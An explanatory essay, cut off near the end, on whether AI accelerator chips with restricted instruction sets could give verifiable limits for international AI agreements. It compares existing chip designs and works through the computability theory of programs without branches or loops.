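# Can restricted instruction sets give verifiable limits on what AI accelerator chips run?

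## What would be restricted, and what is the restriction meant to rule out?

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of neural networks faster than a general processor can. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* that such chips gain speed on the calculations AI needs and sacrifice it on others. But most of them are still programmable, so an owner can use them in ways the manufacturer never planned.

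A restricted instruction set would remove much of that freedom when engineers design the chip. The chip would offer only a few kinds of operation and almost no means of choosing between them, in the hope that an outsider who distrusts the owner could work out what it can run. The idea interests people who want to limit some uses of AI and keep others. Chips are a natural place to set such a limit because they are physical, as the United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) points out, whereas anyone can copy and share data and algorithms. However, the same chip can serve both permitted and forbidden uses.

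### Instructions, branches and the host

A processor works through a program one instruction at a time. An instruction is a command in binary code, such as "add these two numbers" or "copy this number to memory", and the instruction set is all the commands that software can give a particular chip. The processor keeps the memory address of the next instruction in a small store called the program counter. It fetches the instruction at that address, decodes it to determine which circuits to use, and executes it. Then it moves the counter to the next address and repeats the process.

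Without branches, a processor would run every program straight from the first line to the last. A branch is an instruction that writes a different address into the program counter, so that the processor jumps to another part of the program. A conditional branch, such as "if the balance is below zero, go to line 90", does this only when a test is true. A loop is a branch that points backwards, making the processor repeat a stretch of instructions until a test ends the repetition. Programmers call this control flow. It is the main source of a computer's flexibility, since it lets the data determine what the program does next. It also makes programs hard to predict from outside, because even ten lines with a loop in them may finish in a microsecond or never finish.

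An accelerator usually works with a host, an ordinary processor in the same server that runs the main program, copies data to the accelerator, starts it and collects the results. How much the host does varies from chip to chip. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU, in which the host sent every instruction and the accelerator fetched none itself. In such an arrangement, the host can do the branching and looping, so a limit on the accelerator does not necessarily limit what the two can do together.

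### Why so much of the work is one operation

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two of them, take a row of the left grid and a column of the right one, multiply the numbers pair by pair, and add up the products. That gives one number of the answer, and every combination of row and column gives another:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\3&1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-3\\5&3\end{pmatrix}$$

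The 4 at the top left is 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×(−1). This multiplication is also a tiny piece of a neural network. Each row on the left is one example with three input values, and each column of the middle grid belongs to one artificial neuron. In the definition Jouppi and colleagues use, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A common choice is to replace anything negative with zero, which turns the −3 into 0 and leaves the other three results unchanged.

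Multiplying a grid of *m* rows and *k* columns by one of *k* rows and *n* columns takes 2*mkn* operations if each pair of numbers counts as one multiplication and one addition, the convention in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). The example above therefore takes 24 operations and uses the nonlinear function four times, a ratio of only six to one. The ratio grows with the number of inputs, because each output takes 2*k* multiplications and additions but one nonlinear step. With 4,096 inputs, it is 8,192 to one.

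Matrix multiplication also accounts for most of the operations in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) counts 6 × *d* × *f* matrix-multiplication operations in a transformer's feed-forward block, where *d* is the width of the model and *f* is the number of hidden units in the block. The activation functions require only *f* times a small constant. For a model of width 4,096, that is 24,576 matrix operations per hidden unit and a handful of others. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) gives a total for one model of about 14 billion operations in the weight matrices for every token (a word or part of a word). Attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, adds 524,288 matrix-multiplication operations per pair of tokens, or roughly half a billion more when a thousand tokens come before.

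A chip that can only multiply matrices could not run a transformer efficiently by itself, but the list of extra operations it would need is short. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) profiled the training of one layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, on Nvidia V100 GPUs. Matrix products made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went to normalisation, which rescales a set of numbers to a standard range, and to element-wise steps such as the nonlinear function, both of which do little arithmetic on a lot of data. The split of running time reflects the hardware and software of 2020 and will differ on a newer chip, while the split of arithmetic follows from the sizes of the matrices. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) sorts the primary operations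 of a transformer into the same three groups, with no others.

Weights are the learned numbers in the grids, such as the 2, 1 and −1 in the first column of the middle grid above. Two networks of the same shape differ only in their weights, so one may translate a letter and the other write malware using the same sequence of multiplications.

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. The weights stay fixed, and only the input changes from one run to the next.

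Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its outputs. The computer runs the model on examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

### A chip with a short list

Neural networks need little control flow. In *A Correction on my AI chip thoughts*, the programmer geohot (2021) argued that training and inference perform exactly the same operations on every run and that only the data changes. He was explaining why accelerators can rely on clever compilers, but the point also matters for verification. He added that Rice's theorem does not apply here. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. It does not cover a fixed sequence of operations with no branches, because someone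 can read the sequence from top to bottom, count the steps and know in advance when it ends. His claim is a little too strong for current language models, which produce text one token at a time and stop at a point that depends on the output. But this only adds a simple loop around a fixed computation, and the host can run the loop.

The proposal is a chip with few, coarse instructions, each of which triggers a large block of work, such as multiplying two whole matrices, that would take an ordinary processor thousands of instructions. Jouppi and colleagues count about a dozen instructions in the first TPU. The five main ones are: read data from the host, read weights from memory, multiply, apply the nonlinear function, and write the result back. The designers wanted speed and a quick route to production, not verification. A chip designed to convince an outsider would have a similar list, without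 general branches or loops, that could not be extended after manufacture. The outsider could then, in principle, examine everything the list permits.

Few people have explicitly proposed restricting the instruction sets of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) come closest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They want inference-only chips that "cannot practically" do prohibited work, and they also mention an "allow list" of chip operations. They warn that making such chips inefficient enough at training may be extremely difficult or effectively impossible. Surveys of hardware controls leave out the idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms, none of which is a restricted instruction set. The hardware controls that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found in eight treaty proposals are kill-switches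 and limits on bandwidth, speed and numerical precision.

Much of the field has pursued a more flexible approach instead. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describes certified firmware on the chip that would check compliance with whatever rules governments agree on, and governments could change those rules later. Restricting the instruction set gives up this flexibility for something that might be simpler to check.

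### Four boundaries

Whether a short list of allowed instructions works depends on what it is meant to rule out, and people who call for limits on chips have quite different aims.

**AI or other computing.** A government may want to sell chips that can run chatbots but can't be used for code-breaking or weapons simulation. It may also worry that chips sold for scientific computing will be used to run AI. A draft treaty text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, would let an international agency restrict the numerical precision of chips to distinguish the two kinds of work. Restricting the instruction set seems promising because the two appear to use different operations, but how much they differ depends on how much other work people can rewrite as matrix multiplication.

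**Inference or training.** People who fear the development of more capable models are most interested in this boundary. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement under which chips may run existing models but may not take part in large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart note that if the danger comes from training, inference-only chips would let society keep the benefits of the models it has. But they also point out that large training runs and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic. An instruction set would have to exclude something that training needs and inference does not.

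Under one possible restriction, the verifier accepts inference only on models that somebody has examined. Scher and Thiergart imagine an international authority that certifies a particular job, such as running the Llama 70B model on a given server, and issues the code for it. But two models with the same architecture and dimensions use the same instructions in the same order. They differ only in their weights, which are data on a programmable chip. The verifier therefore cannot use a list of permitted operations to tell approved weights from unapproved ones. Enforcing this restriction requires a further measure, such as checking what enters the memory or having manufacturers fix the model's weights in the circuits.

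**Civilian or military use.** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes American and allied export controls on accelerators as meant to limit military and surveillance use by adversaries. A model that finds vehicles in satellite pictures does the same calculation, with the same weights, whether someone uses the results to plan roads or air strikes. An instruction set is therefore unlikely to separate civilian from military use, except by excluding whole classes of models that only armed forces want.

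### How strong a limit is

Saying that a chip "cannot" do something can mean at least three things, and confusing them leads to bad arguments about hardware limits.

In the strict sense, a task is impossible on a chip if no sequence of the chip's instructions can perform it, whatever data the chip is given. For example, a chip with one model's weights built into its wiring and no way to load others cannot run a different model. Limits this strong are rare, and they apply only to the chip itself, since the owner may be able to do the missing steps on the host or on another chip.

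More often, the restricted chip can still do the task, but slowly. The useful measure is then the slowdown factor, which is how many times longer the task takes than on an unrestricted chip of similar cost. Calling a chip "inefficient for training" without giving a number is of little use to a verifier. Scher and Thiergart judge that a state intent on cheating could accept training that is 20% slower, so a factor of 1.2 would not stop such a state. By contrast, CSET estimates that running AI on older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more, and concludes that this makes cutting-edge work on them virtually impossible. The slowdown needed to make a task impractical lies somewhere in between, and depends on the size of the job and the cheater's budget. A factor of 100 that rules out training a frontier model may still leave a small model affordable to train.

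Slowdowns also lose their effect as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, algorithms alone would cancel a tenfold slowdown in roughly two years and a thousandfold slowdown in a little over six. This matters most when the verifier is worried about a fixed level of capability being reached. If the concern is a race, the slowdown remains more effective, because rivals with unrestricted chips also benefit from better algorithms.

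The weakest kind of limit exists only in software that someone can change. The chip has the circuits for the forbidden task, but a rule in its firmware or driver blocks it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sketched an on-chip module that would stop the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware, which could then help enforce limits on use (CNAS, 2024). Such a scheme may be hard to break if engineers build the module well, but anyone who gets past the protection around the software has an unrestricted accelerator. The hope is that a chip with a restricted instruction set would have no forbidden capability to unlock.

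### What "verifiable" adds

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Ansari separates enforcement, which constrains what people can do with a chip, from verification, which lets a regulator or treaty body confirm that a claim about the chip's use is true. A restricted instruction set is a means of enforcement, and it becomes a verifiable limit only if the verifier, the party that does not trust the chip's owner, can establish that the restriction is there.

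This second demand can decide whether rival states reach any agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* says that the rules the United States and China choose would depend largely on which ones they can verify. AI is also hard to inspect. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation.

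The main attraction of a short instruction set is that a verifier could check once what each chip is able to do. With a programmable chip, the verifier has to keep track of what the chip actually does, perhaps by reading code that the owner wants to keep secret. But relying on a single check requires confidence that the silicon matches the published design, that the published list of instructions is complete, and that nobody has altered the chip since. It also requires an argument that the listed instructions can't be combined to do what the restriction is meant to rule out. For example, a clever programmer might be able to train a model on a chip that has been confirmed to have only twelve instructions.

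## How much freedom do existing chips leave their programmers?

Manufacturers already sell chips with almost every degree of programmability, from full to none. They chose these designs for speed, cost and sales, not to make verification possible. The designs differ most in what determines the next operation, which may be a program running on the chip, a compiler, the host or the wiring.

### GPUs

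A program for a GPU is called a kernel. The chip runs thousands of copies of it at once, called threads, each on its own piece of the data. *Analyzing GPU Tensor Core Potential for Fast Reductions* (Carrasco, Vega and Navarro, 2019) describes how programmers organise threads into blocks, whose members can share data and wait for one another, and blocks into a grid that covers the whole job. The host computer starts the kernel, but the GPU then fetches its own instructions, and any thread can test a number, branch or loop. On Nvidia's chips, threads run in bundles of 32. If threads in the same bundle take different branches, the chip runs the two paths in turn, which slows the program, but programmers can still branch wherever they like.

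Nvidia's GPUs have ordinary arithmetic circuits and much less flexible matrix units called tensor cores. Carrasco and colleagues explain that a tensor core performs only one operation, multiplying two small matrices and adding a third. On the V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, the circuits work on four-by-four matrices, although programmers work with sixteen-by-sixteen ones.

A GPU is thus a very restricted accelerator inside a very flexible processor. The threads control which matrices go into the tensor cores and what happens to the results. Software can change almost everything except the number formats, the size of the matrix operation and the amount of memory. Manufacturers have sometimes slowed GPUs down for particular jobs, such as cryptocurrency mining, but they left the flexible processor in place.

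### Compiled schedules

Google's TPUs have become more programmable over time. Since the second generation, which Google built for training as well as inference, each core has had a small processor that fetches instructions, counts loops and can branch. It directs a matrix unit and a vector unit, which does arithmetic on long rows of numbers. A compiler still plans most of the work before the program starts, but the chip can now run a loop without further instructions from the host. The instruction sets of later TPUs therefore include the looping and branching instructions that a restricted design is supposed to leave out.

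Groq, an American chip company, leaves almost all decisions to the compiler. Unlike most processors, Groq's does not make choices while a program runs, such as which data to keep nearby or which instruction to start early. The compiler determines in advance when each unit will act, to the clock cycle, and where every number will be at that moment, so a given program takes the same number of cycles on every run.

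The processor's predictable timing would help a verifier who had the compiled program, who could then work out how long each run should take and investigate any difference. But the owner chooses what to compile, and the processor can add, compare and rearrange numbers as well as multiply matrices, so predictable timing does little to narrow what people can use it for.

### One layer on the first TPU

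The first TPU is less programmable than either, because it cannot fetch instructions. Besides the five main instructions, Jouppi and colleagues list alternative ways to read and write the host's memory, a configuration command, two kinds of synchronisation, a signal to the host, a debugging tag, a command that does nothing and a command to halt, none of which is a branch. The closest thing to a loop is a field that makes the chip repeat an instruction, which the host sets when it sends the instruction.

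Consider a layer of 256 neurons with 512 inputs each, which the TPU must apply to 200 examples. Each number takes up one byte. The host's driver has already translated the model into TPU instructions and copied the weights into the memory on the TPU's card. The work then goes as follows:

1. The host sends Read Host Memory. The TPU copies the 200 examples, 102,400 bytes in all, into a 24-mebibyte store on the chip called the Unified Buffer.
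2. The host sends Read Weights twice. The matrix unit holds a tile of 256 by 256 weights at a time, and this layer has 512 by 256, so it needs two tiles.
3. The host sends Matrix Multiply. The first 256 values of each example pass through the first tile, one example per clock cycle, which takes 200 cycles. A second Matrix Multiply does the same with the other 256 values and the second tile. The chip adds the two sets of results together in stores called accumulators.
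4. The host sends Activate. The TPU applies the nonlinear function to each sum and puts the results in the Unified Buffer. If another layer follows, a synchronisation instruction makes the matrix unit wait for them.
5. The host sends Write Host Memory, and the TPU returns the results. Between layers the host can leave this out, because the next layer's inputs are already in the Unified Buffer.

Excluding synchronisation, that makes seven instructions for 52.4 million operations. Each 12-byte Matrix Multiply instruction triggers 13.1 million multiplications, each with an addition. Data values never affect which instruction comes next. If a sum is negative, the Activate circuit sets it to zero and the sequence continues as before.

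An inspector could read this sequence in a minute, but the host can send a different one a moment later, with other weights, sizes and nonlinear functions. About a dozen instructions were enough to run all six applications that Jouppi and colleagues used as benchmarks, which included a search-ranking model, part of Google's translation system, an image-recognition network and a network from AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go. The designers wanted a chip flexible enough for the neural networks of 2015 and later, and they built one without general control flow.

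### Registers in place of instructions

NVDLA, an inference accelerator whose design Nvidia has published for others to build into their own chips, does not run a stream of instructions. It consists of separate blocks for the common steps of an image-recognition network. One block performs convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Others apply a nonlinear function, shrink the image or rescale the numbers.

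To run a layer, a processor outside the accelerator writes settings into configuration registers, which are small memories that control each hardware block. The settings include the dimensions of the image and the memory addresses of the data and weights. The processor then switches the block on and waits for a signal that the block has finished. Software can choose the settings and the order of the layers, but it can't make a block perform a new kind of operation.

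A full set of NVDLA register values does much the same job as one very long instruction, so NVDLA is closer to the first TPU than it sounds. A verifier would have to examine every permitted setting, as they would every instruction and its options on a TPU. NVDLA has the advantage that anyone can read its design, although reading it does not establish that a particular chip follows it.

### Etched's transformer chip

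The American start-up Etched has changed its account of what its hardware can run. In 2024, it announced Sohu, a chip that it said had the transformer architecture built into its circuits and supported only transformer inference. Etched said Sohu could not run convolutional networks, recurrent networks (which process a sequence by updating a running summary of it), the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. It also said its chips would be useless if state-space models, a newer relative of recurrent networks, replaced transformers.

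The same announcement also said customers could write their own transformer layers, so software would have had some control over the supposedly fixed computation.

By the summer of 2026, Etched was saying that its systems could run more than transformers. Etched (2026) announced in June that they were running DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba, and that they were designed for "models of all shapes". Mamba is a state-space model, a class that Etched had said in 2024 would make its chips useless. In August, Etched (2026) reported that its clusters were already running "non-transformer designs" and that the trading firm Jane Street had received the first rack. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Etched, says the founders' original bet on transformers grew into a broader bet on inference.

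None of these announcements explains whether engineers added circuits or whether the original design could already run such models. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes the arithmetic circuits and memory in general terms, but does not give an instruction set or list the models that the hardware excludes. Some of the trade press still uses the old description. Schilling's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* (June 2026) describes the transformer architecture as cast directly into silicon. Converge Digest's *Etched Emerges from Stealth with $800M Raised for AI Inference Systems* (2026) calls the silicon "transformer-specific" but lists Mamba among the models it runs.

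A verifier therefore takes a risk by relying on what manufacturers say their chips cannot do. A manufacturer that announces its chip "cannot run" a workload may mean that the circuits make it impossible, that it would be slow, or that nobody has written the software. A rule based on Etched's 2024 description would have been wrong about the company's hardware two years later.

Even if a chip could run only one kind of language model, its owner could still choose the weights, and weights can encode more than a language model. Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* describes an experiment in which an engineer built a working processor out of extra layers in a language model. Companies such as Taalas also remove the choice of weights by fixing them in the chip's circuits.

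### Bitcoin miners

Bitcoin mining chips leave their programmers almost no freedom. Miners compete to add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's public record by searching for a number that meets a test. The number is combined with a summary of the block and put through a scrambling function called SHA-256 twice, and the result must be sufficiently small. The only known way to find such a number is to try one after another. A mining chip contains many copies of the circuit for this function and little else. Software supplies the summary, the range of numbers to try and how small the result must be.

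The Bitcoin mining chip cannot multiply matrices, and its owner can't reprogram it to do so. It is useful only for Bitcoin and the few other currencies that use the same function. TechPowerUp says that specialised chips for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, became worthless when Ethereum stopped using mining. A chip this narrow comes closest to what a verifier would like, since its circuits rule out almost everything except one calculation. This is possible because Bitcoin mining is one short function that never changes, whereas neural networks come in many shapes and their owners want to update them.

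The table orders the designs from most to least programmable. Etched's position is uncertain because the company has described its hardware in very different ways.

| Design | What decides the next operation | What software can change | What the circuits fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | The program on the chip, which can branch in every thread | Nearly everything | Number formats and the size of the matrix operation |
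| Later Google TPUs | A small processor in each core, following a compiled program | The program, including its loops and branches | The matrix and vector units |
| Groq's processor | The compiler, before the run | The whole schedule | The units and their timing |
| First Google TPU | The host, one instruction at a time | Order of instructions, sizes, weights, choice of nonlinear function | About a dozen kinds of operation |
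| NVDLA | An outside processor, through registers | Settings, weights and order of layers | The kinds of step each block performs |
| Etched, as described in 2024 | Mostly the circuits | Weights, model size and custom transformer layers | The general form of a transformer |
| Etched, as described in 2026 | Not public | Models of many kinds, including some that are not transformers | Not public |
| Bitcoin miner | The circuits | Input data and the threshold for success | The entire calculation |

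### What programmability costs

If control flow were expensive, competition would push manufacturers to remove it, and restricted chips might appear without a treaty. The evidence only partly supports this hope.

Control logic can take up very little of a chip. Jouppi and colleagues report that it occupied 2% of the first TPU's area, compared with 30% for computation and 37% for data buffers. They add that control logic is much larger and much harder to design in a general-purpose processor or GPU. The TPU ran Google's neural networks about 15 to 30 times faster than the Nvidia K80 GPU or the Intel processor of the same period, and its speed per watt was about 30 to 80 times higher.

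But those ratios reflect other differences besides the absence of branches. The K80 had no matrix units. The TPU also used 8-bit whole numbers, and Jouppi and colleagues note that multiplying these can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. A GPU with matrix units and short number formats gets much of the same benefit while keeping its control flow.

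Etched estimated in 2024 that the circuits for multiplying matrices use only 3.3% of the transistors in Nvidia's H100 GPU, and concluded that programmability takes up the vast majority of the chip's area. It multiplied 528 tensor cores by 512 multiply-and-add circuits each and by 10,000 transistors per circuit, which gives 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors. The arithmetic is roughly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the other transistors include memory and connections that any fast accelerator needs to keep its matrix units supplied. Even on the first TPU, which had hardly any control circuitry, the matrix unit took up only a quarter of the area.

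Energy figures show why memory matters so much. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports a comparison by the start-up Architect Labs between its processor design and a conventional general-purpose core. On average over 20 tasks, the conventional core used 27% of its energy to fetch, decode and issue instructions, and 57% on memory. Removing all the instruction handling and changing nothing else would let the core do about 1.4 times as much work for the same energy. These are the company's estimates for a chip that nobody has manufactured, and they describe a small general processor, where instruction handling should use a larger share of the energy than in an accelerator.

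It should weigh less in an accelerator because each instruction does more work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that handling an instruction costs as much energy as 20 multiply-and-add steps. If each instruction performs one such step, handling accounts for 20 parts in 21, or 95% of the total. A multiplication of two four-by-four matrices contains 64 steps, which brings handling down to 20 parts in 84, or 24%. For the 13.1 million steps in the TPU's Matrix Multiply above, it is practically nothing:

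$$\text{share of energy spent on handling}=\frac{20}{20+n},\qquad n=\text{steps per instruction}$$

Most of the saving therefore comes from making each instruction do more work. A manufacturer can do that without removing any branch instructions, as Nvidia did when it put matrix units inside a programmable GPU.

Matrix units are much faster than ordinary arithmetic units. Carrasco and colleagues put the V100's tensor cores at up to 120 trillion operations per second and its ordinary cores at about 15 trillion, a ratio of eight to one, although the tensor cores multiply at lower precision. The gap can be wider on chips built only for AI. A 2025 paper from the Swiss university EPFL, cited by wafer in *breaking down Etched's Sohu*, puts Amazon's NeuronCore-v2 at 90 trillion operations per second for matrices and 2.3 trillion in its vector unit, or about 39 to one.

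Although these ratios favour large matrix units, chips still need ordinary arithmetic. Steps other than matrix multiplication took up much of the running time in the BERT profile by Ivanov and colleagues, and a chip that left them to the host would have to send data back and forth constantly. The ratios also give programmers a strong reason to rewrite other work as matrix multiplication, because a program that doesn't use the V100's matrix units can reach at most an eighth of the chip's peak speed.

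Memory speed often limits a chip's performance before control does. In the example layer above, the first TPU needs about 0.3 microseconds to put 200 examples through a tile of weights, but about 1.9 microseconds to fetch the tile at the 34 gigabytes per second that Jouppi and colleagues give for its memory. The matrix unit would be idle most of the time, and removing the 2% of the chip devoted to control would not help. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's faster memory alone would triple the speed the TPU achieved.

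### The commercial incentive

Etched put the cost of developing a specialised chip at $50–100 million, and argued that a 1% improvement is enough to justify this when running a model costs more than $10 billion. A narrower chip also needs less software. Etched argued in 2024 that supporting arbitrary programs requires an extremely complicated compiler, whereas a transformer chip needs software only for transformers.

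However, a company that removes flexibility bets that its customers will want the same kind of model for as long as the chip lasts. Google added control after its first TPU, and Etched now advertises the variety of models its hardware can run. In its 2026 announcements, Etched also credits its performance to running the arithmetic circuits at a lower voltage and sharing memory across a cluster, neither of which requires removing control flow.

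Another start-up expects customers to pay for programmability. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) reports that the Dutch company EUCLYD has a working chip that is as efficient as a fixed-function one but fully programmable. The chip has run a complete language model in the laboratory. The company made the comparison with competitors itself, and its full product is not due until 2028, so the claim may not hold up.

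Chipmakers therefore have a much clearer commercial reason to add large matrix units, short number formats and fast memory than to remove branches. A government that wanted chips without general control flow would probably have to require them. Manufacturers could comply without losing much speed on current neural networks, but they would object mainly that customers could not adapt the chips to future ones.

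## Does removing branches and loops limit what a chip can compute?

In theory, a chip with no branches or loops cannot carry out every computation that an ordinary computer can. But most of the computations it loses have no practical use. Programmers can recover much of the rest using arithmetic and a host computer, with a slowdown that varies enormously from task to task.

### Programs without loops

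A program with no branches or loops runs each instruction exactly once, in order. Its running time is therefore a constant equal to its length, as Meyer and Ritchie observed in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967). An engineer could lay out such a program as a circuit in which each instruction becomes a block that takes its inputs from earlier blocks.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so one that adds up 100 numbers cannot add up 101, whereas a program with a loop can take a list of any length. But for inputs of a fixed size, every function can be computed by some circuit, as Wolfram points out in *Circuit complexity*. The crudest circuit stores the right answer to every possible input, which takes 1,024 answers for a 10-bit input and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit input. Useful functions mostly need far smaller circuits, because a circuit can copy the steps of an efficient program.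 Wolfram adds that the depth of the circuit, the number of blocks data must pass through in turn, grows roughly like the number of steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

Removing loops therefore usually makes programs longer and seldom makes a task impossible. If a loop runs 80 times, the programmer can write out its contents 80 times instead, which is called unrolling. A language model with 80 layers of the same shape would need the instructions for one layer 80 times, with different weights each time. An accelerator like the first TPU does not have to store the longer program, because the host sends the instructions while the program runs.

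### Loops with a fixed count

A milder restriction allows loops but fixes the number of repetitions before each loop begins. Meyer and Ritchie studied one such language, LOOP, which works on whole numbers in registers. Its five instructions copy a number, add one to a number, set a number to zero, start a loop and end a loop. "LOOP X" repeats a block X times, using the value X had when the loop began. If X is 3 and the block adds one to X, the block runs three times and leaves X at 6. If the language instead checked X again after each repetition, the same loop might never end.

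LOOP programs always halt, so the language is not universal. It cannot express an open-ended search, such as looking for a counterexample to an unproved theorem for as long as it takes. Wikipedia's *LOOP (programming language)* gives the example of the Ackermann function, which always has an answer but grows too fast for any LOOP program to compute. But LOOP programs can multiply, raise numbers to powers and find the thousandth prime, and Meyer and Ritchie remark that it takes fairly careful analysis to discover a function that LOOP programs can't compute.

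A guarantee that a program will halt is of little use without a limit on how long it will take. Meyer and Ritchie derived such a limit from the program's length and how deeply its loops are nested. With one level of loops, each extra instruction doubles the limit. With two levels, each extra instruction changes the limit to two raised to the power of the previous limit. They note that a program that actually needed the time allowed by seven levels would outlast the Milky Way on any input larger than two, so it might as well loop forever. They also proved that no procedure can always tell whether a program with three or more levels runs faster than its loop depth implies.

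These difficulties arise because a LOOP program can calculate its own loop counts. If every count is a number written into the program, an inspector can work out how many times each block runs by multiplying. For example, the body of a 200-iteration loop inside an 80-iteration loop runs 16,000 times. Calculated counts also allow conditional branches, because a block that runs X times is a conditional branch if X can only be 0 or 1. A restricted chip would therefore have to receive its repeat counts from the host, as the first TPU does.

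### Replacing a branch with arithmetic

A program without branches can still make choices. It calculates the results of both options and then uses arithmetic to keep one of them.

The nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero is called ReLU. Suppose that *c* is 1 if a condition is true and 0 if it is false, and that *a* and *b* are two results between 0 and some maximum *M*. Then the following expression gives *a* if the condition is true and *b* if it is false:

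$$\text{ReLU}(a-M(1-c))+\text{ReLU}(b-Mc)$$

The unwanted result has *M* subtracted from it, which makes it zero or negative, and ReLU turns it into zero.

For example, a bank charges £5 a month if a customer's balance is zero or more and £30 if it is below zero. For a balance of *x* whole pounds, ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*) gives the value of *c*. With *a* = 5, *b* = 30 and *M* = 100, two customers' charges work out as follows:

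| Balance | *c* | First term | Second term | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | 13 − 12 = 1 | ReLU(5 − 0) = 5 | ReLU(30 − 100) = 0 | £5 |
| −£4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | ReLU(5 − 100) = 0 | ReLU(30 − 0) = 30 | £30 |

Every step is a weighted sum, usually followed by ReLU, so this is a neural network with three small layers. The first TPU's Matrix Multiply and Activate instructions do this kind of work. Similar arithmetic can imitate logic gates, the basic parts of ordinary processors.

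Without branches, the chip is slower because it always computes both options. If one takes 1,000 operations and the other 10, the chip does 1,010 every time, plus a few to choose between them. A processor with branches computes only the option it needs. If it needs the short option 99% of the time, it averages about 20 operations, so removing the branch slows the computation by a factor of about 50. If the two options are equally long, the factor is only about two.

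Calculating every outcome separately would usually be hopeless for a long chain of choices, because 20 yes-or-no choices can leave a program in any of about a million situations. Meyer and Ritchie found a way to avoid this while proving a theorem about nested loops. They give every instruction a flag, a number that records whether it is that instruction's turn. One outer loop then repeatedly goes through the whole program. On each pass, only the instruction with its flag on has any effect, and it sets the flag for whichever instruction should come next. A program of 1,000 instructions does roughly 1,000 times as much work this way, because each pass covers all of them to carry out one, but the work does not double with every choice.

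### A computer with one instruction

The `mov` instruction on Intel-compatible processors copies data between memory and registers. It cannot add, compare or branch, yet *mov is Turing-complete* (Dolan, 2013) shows that `mov` instructions with a single jump at the end of the program are universal, meaning they can simulate any Turing machine.

His method compares two symbols by treating each as a memory address. The program writes 0 at the first address and 1 at the second, then reads the first. It reads 1 if the symbols are the same, because the second write replaced the 0, and 0 if they differ. To choose between two values, the program puts them side by side in memory and uses the 0 or 1 to select which to read.

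Dolan's program goes through the Turing machine's rules one at a time. It runs the same instructions whether or not a rule applies, but they have no effect if it doesn't. Because a finite list of `mov` instructions always ends, the jump sends the processor back to the start every time, without testing anything. The program stops by reading from an invalid address, which crashes it. Dolan therefore removes conditional branches but keeps the loop. *The M/o/Vfuscator*, a talk based on his paper, presents a working compiler that translates ordinary source code in this way.

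The trick depends on addresses that the program calculates from its data. A chip that allowed only addresses written into the program would block it. The program would then have to read every cell of memory and use arithmetic to keep the right value, so one lookup among a million cells would take a million reads. An inspector would therefore need to check how instructions find their data as well as what they do with it.

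The inspector must also check where the chip keeps its instructions. If the chip can write results into that memory, it can produce and run a program that nobody has examined. Dolan considered this cheating and didn't let his program do it, but an accelerator's owner would have no reason to follow that rule.

According to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, tools such as configuration formats and text editors almost always turn out to be universal by accident. But universality only means that a task is possible given enough time and memory, and running a modern AI model through Dolan's Turing machine would be impractically slow.

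### The host supplies the loop

The jump that Dolan's construction needs can be on the host instead of the chip. The host can send the accelerator a sequence of instructions, read one number from the results and decide whether to send the sequence again, as hosts already do when running language models.

The host and accelerator together are therefore universal, up to the limits of their memory. The host was already universal on its own, so the pairing matters because it lets the owner combine the host's ability to branch and loop with the accelerator's speed.

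If the host handles branches and loops for the accelerator, the slowdown depends on how often the host has to decide what runs next. Suppose, for illustration, that each exchange between them takes 10 microseconds. If the accelerator then works for 10 milliseconds, the exchange makes the job only 0.1% slower. If it works for just one microsecond, the job takes 11 times as long. Removing loops from the chip therefore slows programs made of many tiny steps that each depend on the last, such as following links from record to record in a database. It has little effect on work done in large blocks, such as running large neural networks.

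### What an inspector can work out

Ideally, a verifier would determine what a program computes, but Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that can do this for every program.

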